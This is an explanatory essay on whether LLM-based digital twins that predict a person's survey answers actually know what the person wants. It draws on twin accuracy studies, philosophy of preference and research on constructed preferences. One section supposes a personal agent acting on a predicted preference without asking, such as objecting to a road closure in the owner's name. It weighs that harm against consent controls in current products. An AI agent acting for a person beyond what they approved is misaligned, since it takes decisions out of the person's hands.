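# Whether predicting a person's stated answers amounts to knowing what they want

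## What is the difference between predicting an answer and knowing what someone wants?

Researchers and companies can now give a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, data about one person and have it answer questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. Twins often match the real people's answers, and some firms already sell panels of artificial respondents to market researchers. A related product, the personal agent, uses a model of its owner's wishes to write messages, make bookings and buy things for them. Both products raise the question of how a person's preferences relate to what they say and do, which economists and philosophers argued over long before language models existed.

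Suppose Joan lives on a street that drivers use as a short cut. The town council sends her a survey with the question "Should the council close this road to cars?" A digital twin built from her earlier survey answers and a long interview predicts that she will tick "no", and she does. Over the next month she reads the council's traffic counts, asks the fire station about access, and talks to the corner shopkeeper and to the couple opposite, who have small children. By the end of the month she favours closing the road.

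The twin predicted Joan's answer correctly, but she could have ticked "no" to closing the road for several different reasons. She may have firmly wanted the road open and changed her mind later, in which case the twin was also right about what she wanted that day. She may have had no view and ticked the box that sounded like less trouble. Or she may have wanted for years a street that children could cross, and ticked "no" only because she wrongly believed that closure would keep ambulances out. In that last case, the twin's prediction was correct but didn't show what she wanted.

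### Four things that can come apart

A *stated answer* is what a person says or ticks when asked. Haste, politeness and the wording of the question all affect it. The council's question left out whether residents could still drive to their own doors, at what hours, and for how long. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on how economists understand preference, gives the example of "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer". Its author has no general preference between them, because the choice depends on the time of day, the food and the weather. The options have to include everything that matters to the person, and no survey question does that. The philosopher Dennett (1981) noticed in *True Believers* that having to put a wish into words can change the wish. People often have to say something more specific than they meant, like a diner who orders baked beans and is then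 asked how many. Once they have said it, they have an interest in getting exactly that. Joan's form had two boxes, and what she had in mind may have been much vaguer than either.

A *choice with something at stake* can differ from a person's stated answer. Suppose the couple opposite come to Joan's door with a petition for closure. She might sign it because she has to go on living across from them, even though she ticked "no" in private the day before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely takes nothing when the fruit basket holds a single apple, but would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. An observer who saw only the first choice might conclude that she does not care for apples. Erna arguably does prefer, all things considered, to go without rather than take the last piece, but the observer needs to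 know about her manners to interpret her choice.

Joan's *present preference* is how she ranks the options now, whatever she says or signs. People have long disputed whether such a preference exists apart from behaviour. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping the mental state. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use "behaviourism" for the general view that preferences merely redescribe what people do. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real but unobservable, as electrons are. One argument for mentalism is that people have preferences about things they cannot choose. Joan may wish that the council had closed the road thirty years ago, before her children were born, but no ballot will ever offer her that. Even a strict behaviourist can distinguish a single tick from the wider pattern of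 what Joan says and does, so an answer can differ from a preference on either view, though the gap is narrower for the behaviourist.

Her *reflective preference* is what she would favour, and keep favouring, after adequate information and thought, though philosophers disagree about what counts as adequate. It can differ from her present preference even if she made no mistake and answered sincerely; she may have honestly opposed closure in the first week. The view she holds after a month may not be her reflective preference either. If her neighbours wore her down, or if everything she read came from one side, she may return to "no" by the spring. In that case, her original tick was closer to her reflective preference than her opinion after a month was.

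### How a twin works, and what a personal agent adds

Developers build a twin from a file of material about the person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used a two-hour spoken interview about the participant's life and opinions, a set of survey answers, or both. When someone asks the twin a question, software puts this file in the prompt, the text that the model receives before the question, with an instruction to imitate the person. A prompt printed in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) begins "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human" and includes an instruction to treat the data as evidence of how the person behaves rather than as a script. The model then answers a question that the file doesn't already answer. Developers can also train the model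 by adjusting its internal parameters on many people's files and answers, so that it learns how people with a file like Joan's tend to respond to a question like the council's.

A digital twin's output is a guess at a person's answer, which developers check against the answer the person actually gave. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) write in *Synthetic Personalities* that every twin is "by design a lossy representation". No file captures a whole person, and the aim is a likeness close enough to be useful. That is a sensible aim for a market researcher who wants to know how a thousand people will fill in a form, and it doesn't require a view about what those people want.

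A personal agent starts from a similar model of a person and then acts on it. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that represent a user's goals and values over long periods and can act on inferred intentions without waiting for a command. It sets out four levels of human involvement. At the first, the agent automates fragments of a task and the user stays involved in everything. At the second, it carries out longer stretches of work while the user still steers the main decisions. At the third, it takes routine decisions itself and the user steps in at a few checkpoints. At the fourth, it runs a whole area of the user's affairs and the user mostly inspects the results afterwards. Users can revise their goals or withdraw the delegation at every level.

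OpenAI launched personal agents called dots in September 2026, promising work "done the way you would do it, sometimes before you even think to ask". Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* repeats the company's example of a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The tester's dot found the omission, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved it.

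A twin's "no" becomes one row in a spreadsheet, but an agent working from the same file might write to the council in Joan's name to object.

### Three theses

One position, the knowledge thesis, is that predicting a person accurately is the same as knowing what they want. Everyday judgments support it. People say their close friends know what they want, apparently because those friends predict them well. If a friend orders for Joan while Joan parks the car, and gets it right year after year, then the friend knows what Joan likes. It would be strange to deny this just because the friend can't observe Joan's thoughts directly.

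Dennett describes a way to predict a creature's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the creature ought to believe, given what it has been able to learn, and what it ought to want, given its needs, then expects it to act accordingly. Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively this way really does have beliefs and desires, and that which ones it has depends on which attributions predict best. On this view, there is no hidden fact about a person's wishes for a sufficiently good predictor to miss. If a person's behaviour is too inconsistent for any one set of attributions to predict it best, Dennett concludes that there is no fact of the matter about exactly what the person wants.

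The change in Joan's answer over the month doesn't refute the thesis either. A predictor with an accurate model of Joan would have foreseen both her "no" on the day of the survey and her "yes" once she had seen the traffic counts. On this view, the twin in the story failed because it didn't predict both answers.

Dennett, however, asks for more than correct predictions. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from the physics of his body but never notice that he is placing an order for shares. They miss that many other movements would have placed the same order. A similar objection applies to a twin that predicts Joan's "no" only because most people her age on such streets say "no". The knowledge thesis is most plausible for a predictor that is right about a person in many kinds of situations and bases its predictions on what the person believes and wants.

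The more modest evidence thesis holds that prediction is a fallible guide to what a person wants, better in some domains than in others. The economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) argue this about choices in *How Are Preferences Revealed?* They separate revealed preferences, which would make sense of what a person did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. When a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, the two coincide. But when an employee puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares, her choice probably reflects, among other things, a misunderstanding of the risk.

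Beshears and colleagues list five conditions under which a person's choices tend to be a misleading guide to what she wants: she accepts a default, the problem is complicated, she has little experience of it, others have marketed to her, or the costs and benefits fall at different times. Most of these apply to the question of Joan's road. She has never lived on a closed street, both camps have put leaflets through her door, and the detours start at once while the quiet comes later.

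A person can give opposite answers to the same question just because of when she is asked. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, a person gives full weight to whatever happens today and half weight to everything later. An investment takes 4 units of well-being on the day it is made and returns 6 in the following period. Well in advance, both amounts are in the future, so the investment's value is −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1, and she is for it. On the day itself, the loss counts in full, so the value is −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, and she is against it. If Joan is like this, she will support a closure planned for next summer and oppose the same closure on the morning the barriers arrive. A twin could predict both answers without error, but that wouldn't settle which one to respect. Beshears and colleagues say that settling it takes additional assumptions about what is good for a person.

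To use a twin to learn what Joan wants, we have to infer her answer from the twin's output, and then infer what she wants from her answer. A more accurate twin makes only the first inference more reliable. Similarly, a friend who can always predict what Joan will order for lunch may have no idea whether she would be happier in another town.

According to the authorship thesis, knowing what someone wants differs in kind from predicting her, because she partly settles what she wants. Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, distinguishes theoretical questions, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", which people answer by discovering something already there, from deliberative questions, such as "What am I going to do now?", which they answer by deciding. When Joan asks herself whether she is for closing the road, she usually makes up her mind by reaching a conclusion about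 the road, the children and the fire engines, rather than by examining her past conduct for clues. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a similar thought from Robert Nozick, for whom a person gives reasons their weights in deciding, rather than finding them already weighted. If that is right, then on the day of the survey there may have been no fact yet about how much a quiet street mattered to Joan compared with a short drive to work.

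In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, McGeer (2007) explains a person's authority about her own attitudes as "maker's knowledge". A person has this authority because she forms and maintains her attitudes, not because she observes them especially well. McGeer takes from Moran the case of someone who perceives every state of her own mind flawlessly but cannot shape any of them. Such a person would know her own mind as a telepath knows someone else's, with complete information but no control. On the authorship thesis, a twin that predicts a person's answers perfectly is in the telepath's position.

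Joan can still be wrong about her own mind. If she says she supports closing the road but keeps campaigning against it, others can challenge her, and McGeer thinks that part of having authority over one's mind is answering such challenges by changing what one says or does. Moran also accepts that people have to discover some things about themselves, and a taste for chocolate seems more like something to find out than to decide. So the thesis is strongest where people deliberate, as Joan did about the road. A friend who can predict exactly how Joan will vote still doesn't fill in her ballot paper, and Joan would object if the friend did, even if the friend marked the right box.

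### When the agent does not ask

If a twin mispredicts which box Joan would tick, or predicts the box correctly but is wrong about what she wants, a survey estimate is slightly off. Joan isn't affected and can still spend her month reading. But if an agent objects to the closure on her behalf, the council may count the objection, and she may have trouble withdrawing it.

How bad it is for an agent to act on a prediction of Joan's answer instead of asking her depends on which thesis is true. If prediction is knowledge, an agent that predicts well enough has done what Joan wanted and saved her the postage. If prediction is fallible evidence, the agent has taken a risk on her behalf where the evidence is weak. If the authorship thesis is true, Joan loses something even when the prediction is correct, because she would have made up her mind when asked, and the agent has taken away that chance.

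Even the knowledge thesis leaves open whether an agent has permission to act on what it knows. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* gives the example of a budget, which limits spending but does not authorize the agent to buy. Current products distinguish to some degree between knowing what a user wants and having permission to do it. Dots need explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*, and users can add rules about when the agent must ask. Meta's agent, Muse, asks permission before it sends a message, so for now it would show Joan the letter to the council first. At the top level that Wu and colleagues describe, if she had delegated her dealings with the council, she would find the letter when she later checked what the agent had done.

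## How accurately can a person's answers be predicted, and what does the score measure?

One correct "no" from Joan's twin could be luck. To measure how accurate twins are, researchers build them for many people, ask each person and their twin the same questions, and count the matching answers. The count is hard to interpret because a predictor with no information about Joan will also match many of her answers, and Joan herself wouldn't answer every question the same way twice.

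### A thousand people and their twins

Park and colleagues ran such a test with 1,052 US adults. A voice program interviewed each participant for two hours. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five games for money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. In the study's 2026 revision, the twins run on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5.

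The researchers scored the twins on 150 of the survey questions. They dropped 27 others that nearly repeated an interview question, such as whether the person was born in the United States, because a twin could have copied the answer from the interview. Where a twin's file included survey answers, the researchers removed only the answer it had to predict. When a twin predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, for example, its file still contained that person's view of sex between young teenagers.

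| Predictor | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned open model with interview and surveys | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
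| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row is the participants' *retest agreement*, the share of questions they answered the same way both times. Dividing a twin's accuracy by it gives *normalized accuracy*, which is 72.8/79.5, or about 92%, for the twin with the fullest file. (The 2024 version of the study, which used the older model GPT-4o, reported 85%.) Dividing is sensible because it seems unfair to mark a twin down for missing an answer that the person wouldn't have repeated. But a score of 92% doesn't show that the twin captures nearly everything there is to learn about the person. Always giving the sample's most common answer, which treats all 1,052 people as the same person, already produces a normalized accuracy of 75%.

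Predicting the most common answer to each question gives a *baseline*, a score that a predictor can reach without any information about the individual. Out of 150 questions, the baseline matches about 89 of a typical participant's answers, the twin matches 109, and the participant's own answers two weeks later match 119. The twin therefore gains 20 of the 30 questions between the baseline and the retest figure. In percentages, this is (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5/20.2, or about 67%. A twin given only a person's age, gender, race, party and ideology gains fewer than two questions over the baseline.

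The 67% figure has its own weaknesses. It depends on a baseline, the most common answer, which can't be known until many people have been asked the question. It is also scaled so that retest agreement is the maximum, although a predictor could in principle do better, since a person's second answer is as unsteady as her first.

Park and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model, the open Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions it would face. With demographics alone, the same training produced only 62.2%, so most of the improvement came from what people had said about themselves. An ordinary statistical method, which learned from about 840 people's answers to each question, reached 72.6%. The prompted twin did equally well without seeing anyone's answer to the question, which is its advantage over older methods.

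Normalized accuracy can also make two different results look alike. Park and colleagues sorted the survey questions by how much people's underlying answers drift over two years. On the least stable third, the twin matched 68.8% of answers and people repeated 74.6% of their own. On the most stable third, the figures were 74.7% and 81.7%. Normalized accuracy was therefore 92% on the least stable questions and 91% on the most stable, even though the twin made about six more mistakes per hundred on the least stable. The normalized scores are similar because people also repeated fewer of their own answers on those questions, but the extra mistakes may still matter to someone who wants to know what Joan thinks.

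The average also mixes questions about what people want with questions about their circumstances. Of the 150 questions, 35 concern facts and behaviour, such as whether the person has a supervisor at work. The fullest twin matched people's answers to 81% of these, compared with 71% of questions on political attitudes and 69% on social and moral attitudes. Some of the difference comes from the number of answer options, so the researchers also calculated agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. On facts and behaviour, the twin scored 0.49 and people's own retest answers scored 0.63. On social and moral attitudes, the twin scored 0.40 and the retest 0.62, the widest gap of any group of survey questions.

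The interviews help explain this, because participants had stated or clearly implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts but only about a quarter of those about attitudes. One participant mentioned having been on disability for about 17 years, which leaves little doubt about the answer to the question about a supervisor. Another was "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations", and a model inferred that person's view of the death penalty from this. The inference is reasonable, but plenty of people hold one or two views that don't fit their general politics. A twin predicting Joan's view of her road is usually making the second kind of inference.

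A little of the score also comes from how people happened to answer at the first sitting. When Park and colleagues checked the same predictions against the second set of answers, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, presumably because the twin's file contained other answers from the first sitting.

### Why a twin can be close to everyone and still not tell them apart

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less encouraging result. The research started from Twin-2K-500, a public data set of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions each. In an earlier test, digital twins built from these data had predicted held-back answers with 72% accuracy, or 88% after normalizing. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, registered their plans in advance, and had the twins answer the same questions using OpenAI's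 GPT-4.1. The studies had 164 outcomes, including whether people would share a particular article and how they felt about employers using algorithms to hire.

Many of the answers were points on a scale, so the researchers measured how close the twin's answer was to the person's rather than whether the two matched exactly. They divided the average distance between the answers by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

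By this measure, twins with the full data scored 0.748 and twins with only demographic data scored 0.746, a difference that chance could easily produce. Adding hundreds of answers about a person's character, reasoning and spending therefore barely changed the twins' accuracy. The model with no personal data scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers on each outcome, which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. It averaged about 0.20, roughly the correlation between height and intelligence. When the twins were given only demographics, it was 0.145.

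Predictions can have high accuracy but low correlation with people's answers, because those answers tend to bunch together. Suppose Joan and three neighbours rate their support for closing the road from 1 to 7, and they answer 3, 4, 4 and 5. Predicting 4 for everyone is off by half a point on average, which gives an accuracy of 1 − 0.5/6, or about 0.92, but doesn't show which neighbour supports the closure most. The correlation is strictly undefined when the predictions don't vary, and Peng and colleagues count it as zero.

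Correlation can also improve while accuracy stays the same. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins predict 3 for both, while twins with full data predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point out, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order. In the real answers to that question, full data similarly raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

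The right measure depends on what the prediction is for. A campaign looking for the residents most likely to support closure can use a good ranking even if every predicted score is too high. An agent that has to answer the council for Joan needs her actual answer, so ranking her correctly against her neighbours isn't enough.

The twins in these studies also resembled the generic model more than they resembled the people. On average, a full twin's answer differed by only 0.175 of the scale from that of the model with no personal data, and by 0.252 from the real person's.

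Park and colleagues later repeated this comparison on 200 of their participants and got the opposite result for twins with rich data. Their demographic twins, like Peng's, agreed more with the generic model (75% of questions) than with the person (61%). Twins with the interview and survey answers agreed with the person on 73% and with the generic model on 64%. When these twins' answers differed from the generic model's, they matched the person's about two-thirds of the time. This is better evidence that a twin captures something about an individual than any overall accuracy score, because it concerns the cases where the individual's answer differs from the generic one.

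The two studies used different models, but that is probably not the main reason their results differ. Even with the older GPT-4o, interviews and surveys raised accuracy in Park's study from 56.2% to 68.3%. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and did no better with them overall.

The data and the questions seem more important. Park's twins were given a life story and answers to other questions from the same survey they were tested on. Peng's twins were given mostly answers to personality scales and had to predict reactions to unfamiliar material, so the information they needed may have been missing. When Peng and colleagues trained a standard statistical model on the same full data, plus 650 people's answers to the question being predicted, its correlation with people's answers was still below 0.29. A file of personality scores might be equally unhelpful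 about Joan's road, while a file of her views on parking and speed limits could be very useful.

The main scores can't be compared directly, because Park's counts exact matches and Peng's measures how far predictions fall from the actual answers. Correlations across people are slightly more comparable. Park's fullest twins reached 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers, but the method used tends to give higher figures than Peng's ordinary correlation. Park's study has eleven authors, five of whom have stakes in companies that simulate people. The team designed the study and collected the data before the companies existed, but revised the study afterwards. The interviews have not been released, for privacy reasons, whereas anyone can rerun Peng's test from the published data.

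### Predicting a person from people in general

A model can also predict people's choices well without any information about them. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of short biographies and asked "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Each biography described a whole life, including work, income, family, hobbies, and the age and cause of death. The analysis covers about 2,900 people and nearly 30,000 choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs with no information about the participants.

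Two people who saw the same pair of lives picked the same one 61% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. The model's correlation with a given person was 0.33 when it answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first, which corresponds to about 68% agreement. The model's answer therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's answer did.

When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they repeated their choice 74% of the time. Dividing the predictor's 68% accuracy by 74% gives a normalized accuracy of about 92%, the same as for Park's twins, which used two-hour interviews and survey answers. A normalized accuracy of 92% is therefore not evidence, on its own, that a predictor knows anything about the person whose answers it predicts. The comparison doesn't show that the interviews were useless, because the tasks are too different.

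Abdel Haq and colleagues explain the model's success with a simple statistical account of the choices. They estimate that in an average pair about 80% of people really prefer the same life, and that people choose as if at random around 30% of the time. Another person's choice is a poor guide because that person may be in the minority or may not have been paying attention. The model is less erratic, and when it reasons first it picks the majority's favourite in an estimated 92% of pairs. Its predictions didn't meaningfully improve when it was given each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, or when their answers to eight questions on subjects like work, money and risk were added.

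The researchers claim to have learned about the preferences of Americans in general, but say they can't establish what a specific individual prefers. In an average pair, one person in five really prefers the less popular life, and a model that predicts the majority's choice can't identify that person. It would be right about the other four only because they agree with the majority. A defender of the knowledge thesis should therefore look at a predictor's accuracy for people who differ from the majority, as well as its average accuracy.

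### When answers cost money

Answering a survey question costs nothing, but people could win or lose a few dollars in the five games that Park and colleagues ran. In one, a participant divided $5 between herself and a stranger, who had to accept whatever she gave. In another, she could send some of her $3 to a partner, who received three times the amount and decided how much to return. In a third, four people could pay into a common pot that doubled in value before they shared it equally. Participants knew that one of the games would determine their bonus.

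Richer data did not improve these predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for twins with interviews and surveys and 0.27 for twins with only demographics, which was not a significant difference. Predicting the sample's average choice for everybody did about as well, with an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

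Twins were also poor at identifying the more generous players. Within each game, the correlation between twins' choices and people's choices averaged 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's first and second choices. A fine-tuned model reduced the error to 0.24, but did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

One reason is that people said little in their interviews that was relevant to the games. No transcript stated how the person would play, and Park and colleagues found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. They also suggest that interviews reveal people's values and self-image, but not how these affect behaviour when money or reputation is involved. With so little relevant information, the twins' choices seem to have stayed close to the model's default answers. With no personal data, the model sent half the money to its partner in the second game. Twins with interviews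 and surveys sent 52% on average, and the real participants sent 68%.

The games involved small sums and odd situations, and people made exactly the same choice twice only about half the time, so the games may be a poor guide to how people handle their savings. But they were the part of the study where participants chose for real money, and the twins' accuracy on survey answers didn't carry over to them. That should worry anyone who plans to let a personal agent spend their money because it scored well on a survey.

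### A twin that never wavers

Park and colleagues also ran the twins of 200 participants twice, with the same files and questions. The twins given interviews and surveys repeated 95% of their survey answers, while the people they represented repeated 80% of their own after two weeks. In the games, the twins made the same choice 87% of the time and the people 53%. Twins aren't always more consistent than people, though. In an earlier check on 100 participants, twins run on GPT-4o repeated 79% of their survey answers and the people 81%.

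Scoring twins by accuracy favors those that give consistent answers. Suppose Joan is torn about closing the road and would tick "no" on six days out of ten. Her twin would score best by predicting "no" every time, and would score worse if its answers varied as hers do. But anyone who questioned the consistent twin repeatedly would think Joan firmly opposed closing the road.

Developers can recover some of the lost information by asking the twin how likely each answer is. Park and colleagues did this for 200 people and found that the probabilities were well calibrated, so answers given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. A twin might therefore report a 60% chance that Joan will tick "no", which shows the uncertainty that a flat "no" would hide. But it would report the same 60% for a neighbour who has opposed closure for years if his file contained very little about roads.

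## Do people have a preference before they are asked?

A twin that gives Joan a 60% chance of ticking "no" may have too little in its file. Or Joan may form her preference about the road only while she reads the question. In that case a fuller file wouldn't help, because there is no preference before then for a researcher to collect.

A *constructed preference* is one that someone forms while answering or choosing. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, repeats a joke by the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". The first is like a person who already has preferences but may misreport them, the second is like a person who knows their preferences and can simply state them, and the third is like a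 person who forms preferences when asked. Slovic thinks the third is closest to the truth, at least for options that are important, complicated and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. On the cover of a 2006 collection with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people construct preferences from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones.

### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

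If Joan already has a ranking of the options, two equivalent ways of asking for it should produce the same ranking. Slovic calls this requirement procedure invariance. Simple bets are a good way to test it, because an experimenter can state everything relevant about a bet in one line.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a safe bet, with a high chance of winning a little, and a long shot, with a lower chance of winning much more. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average gain from either bet was about $3.95 per play.

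The men first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. The table shows how their choices and prices combined across six pairs.

| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

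The men chose the safe bet about half the time but asked more for the long shot 88% of the time. Whenever they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of them (73%) later put a higher price on the long shot. The men who reversed weren't indifferent between the bets, since they had rated their original preferences as strong as the other men had.

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether carelessness could explain this. Suppose that each man has one real preference, which favours the safe bet with probability p, and that he sometimes slips when choosing and sometimes when pricing. Call the four shares in the table a, b, c and d, reading across. Some algebra removes the unknown rates of slipping and leaves

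p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)].

With the figures in the table, the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p = ½, so no rates of random slipping fit the results exactly. At p = ½, the closest fit, slips would produce the two kinds of conflict equally often, but the men produced one kind in 42.5% of cases and the other in 3.1%.

Reversals also occurred when people played for money. In a third experiment, 14 men went through the bets three times, heard their earlier answers before giving a final one, and then played on a roulette wheel. Six always reversed and five sometimes did. Slovic reports that in a Las Vegas casino, 87% of the players who chose the safe bet in a typical pair put a higher price on the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics".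 They listed thirteen ways in which the result might be irrelevant to economics, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals still occurred in their experiments.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people work out the two answers differently. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and adjust it down for the odds, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds count for more. One participant defended his price for a long shot by noting that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was far less than half, he said he hadn't been thinking of the odds.

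Suppose a twin correctly predicts all of one man's answers. The man chooses the safe bet in the pair above, but he prices it at $3.90 and the long shot at $7.50, which are typical figures for the experiment. He prefers the long shot if his prices show what the bets are worth to him, but the safe bet if his choice shows what he wants. He can't prefer each bet to the other, so at least one of the twin's correct predictions isn't a guide to which bet he wants.

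The conflict can also cost him money. An experimenter sells him the long shot for $7.50, lets him swap it for the safe bet, which he says he prefers, and then buys the safe bet back for $3.90. He has lost $3.60 without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

A defender of the knowledge thesis could reply that the man has a preference about each situation: he wants the safe bet when he chooses and the long shot when he sets prices. But when Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 men who had played for money and urged them to resolve the conflict, nine changed an answer, six after a little persuasion and three after seeing how they could lose money. The other two refused, saying that both answers expressed their true feelings. The reply may be right about those two. The other nine seem to have treated the conflict as a mistake, and you couldn't tell from a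 perfect record of their original answers which one they would drop.

Pricing and choosing each distort the preferences people express. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to overpricing of the long shot. People set a price on it, then preferred a sum of cash below that price to the bet. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make them equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. When people choose, they seem to give more weight to whichever feature is easiest to justify.

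Slovic also describes a choice between cleaner air and a better computer, which is closer to Joan's situation. People tended to choose the air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them did both. The council might learn that Joan would choose a closed road over free parking permits, but would pay more each year for the permits. A twin could predict both answers, and the council would still not know which to give her.

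### A price that starts from a random number

In preference reversals, people give conflicting answers to two different questions. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), tested whether an irrelevant number could change the answer to a single question. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students first wrote down whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. The students knew they might have to buy one of the products.

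Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. For the better of two wines, the averages were $38 and $12. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. They apparently knew which product they liked more, but not how much either was worth to them.

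Further experiments used an unpleasant noise, so that people could sample exactly what they were pricing. Each person first said whether they would listen again for a particular sum, then set their own price. In one experiment, people who had first considered 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents to hear the noise again, and people who had first considered 10 cents asked for 40. The gap didn't close over nine rounds. In another experiment, people considered three different sums, one before each of three noises. Those who started with 10 cents and ended with 90 asked for 45 cents for the last noise, while those who considered the sums in the opposite order asked for 63. The first sum seems to have had more influence than the most recent one.

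Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, settle on one for no good reason, and then keep their later answers consistent with it. They call this coherent arbitrariness. If they are right, a twin's file could be very informative about a person's later answers even though the first was arbitrary. Suppose a leaflet mentioning a ten-minute detour once led Joan to say she would accept ten minutes for a quieter street. Her later answers about detours might fit that figure closely, and a twin could predict them well from it, although a different leaflet would have produced a different set of consistent answers.

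The size of the effect is in doubt, however. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Students who had considered 50 cents asked for 29% more than those who had considered 10 cents, about half the original percentage difference. Relative to the spread in people's answers, the effect was 0.26, against 0.94 in the original, and chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.253). The original study had capped answers above a dollar, and when the researchers removed that cap from their own analysis, the effect disappeared.

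Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that this experiment was too imprecise to show much. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, so a low number had little room to pull them down, and the results were compatible with either no effect or a large one. They also reported successful repetitions of the social security experiment, including one with real purchases.

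Pooled evidence supports a smaller effect than the original study found. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept. They found a moderate overall effect, which was stronger when the number wasn't random. A number that isn't random may look like a hint about the product's value, and responding to that is reasonable. A broader review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, found a large effect overall but a reduced or absent one for random numbers.

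Problems with the data behind another paper that Ariely co-wrote are a further reason to rely on the later studies. In August 2026, Simonsohn and colleagues concluded in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that someone had tampered with the data behind that paper, a 2002 study of deadlines. In *An Update*, Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the data and said that the surviving records couldn't explain them. Retraction Watch reported that the paper was then retracted. These findings don't directly concern the keyboard and noise experiments, but nobody can check the data from the noise experiment that Maniadis and colleagues repeated, because they no longer exist. It seems safe to say that an irrelevant number can shift a price somewhat, but not that it can more than triple one.

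### An answer from the reasons that come to mind

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), Zaller and Feldman reject the idea that most people have political opinions as specific as the questions in a typical survey. In their model, most people have conflicting ideas about most issues and answer from whichever ones come to mind at that moment. This would explain why people's answers change between surveys and why small changes to a questionnaire affect them. Having conflicting ideas differs from having no opinion at all, since a person in this state has plenty of relevant thoughts.

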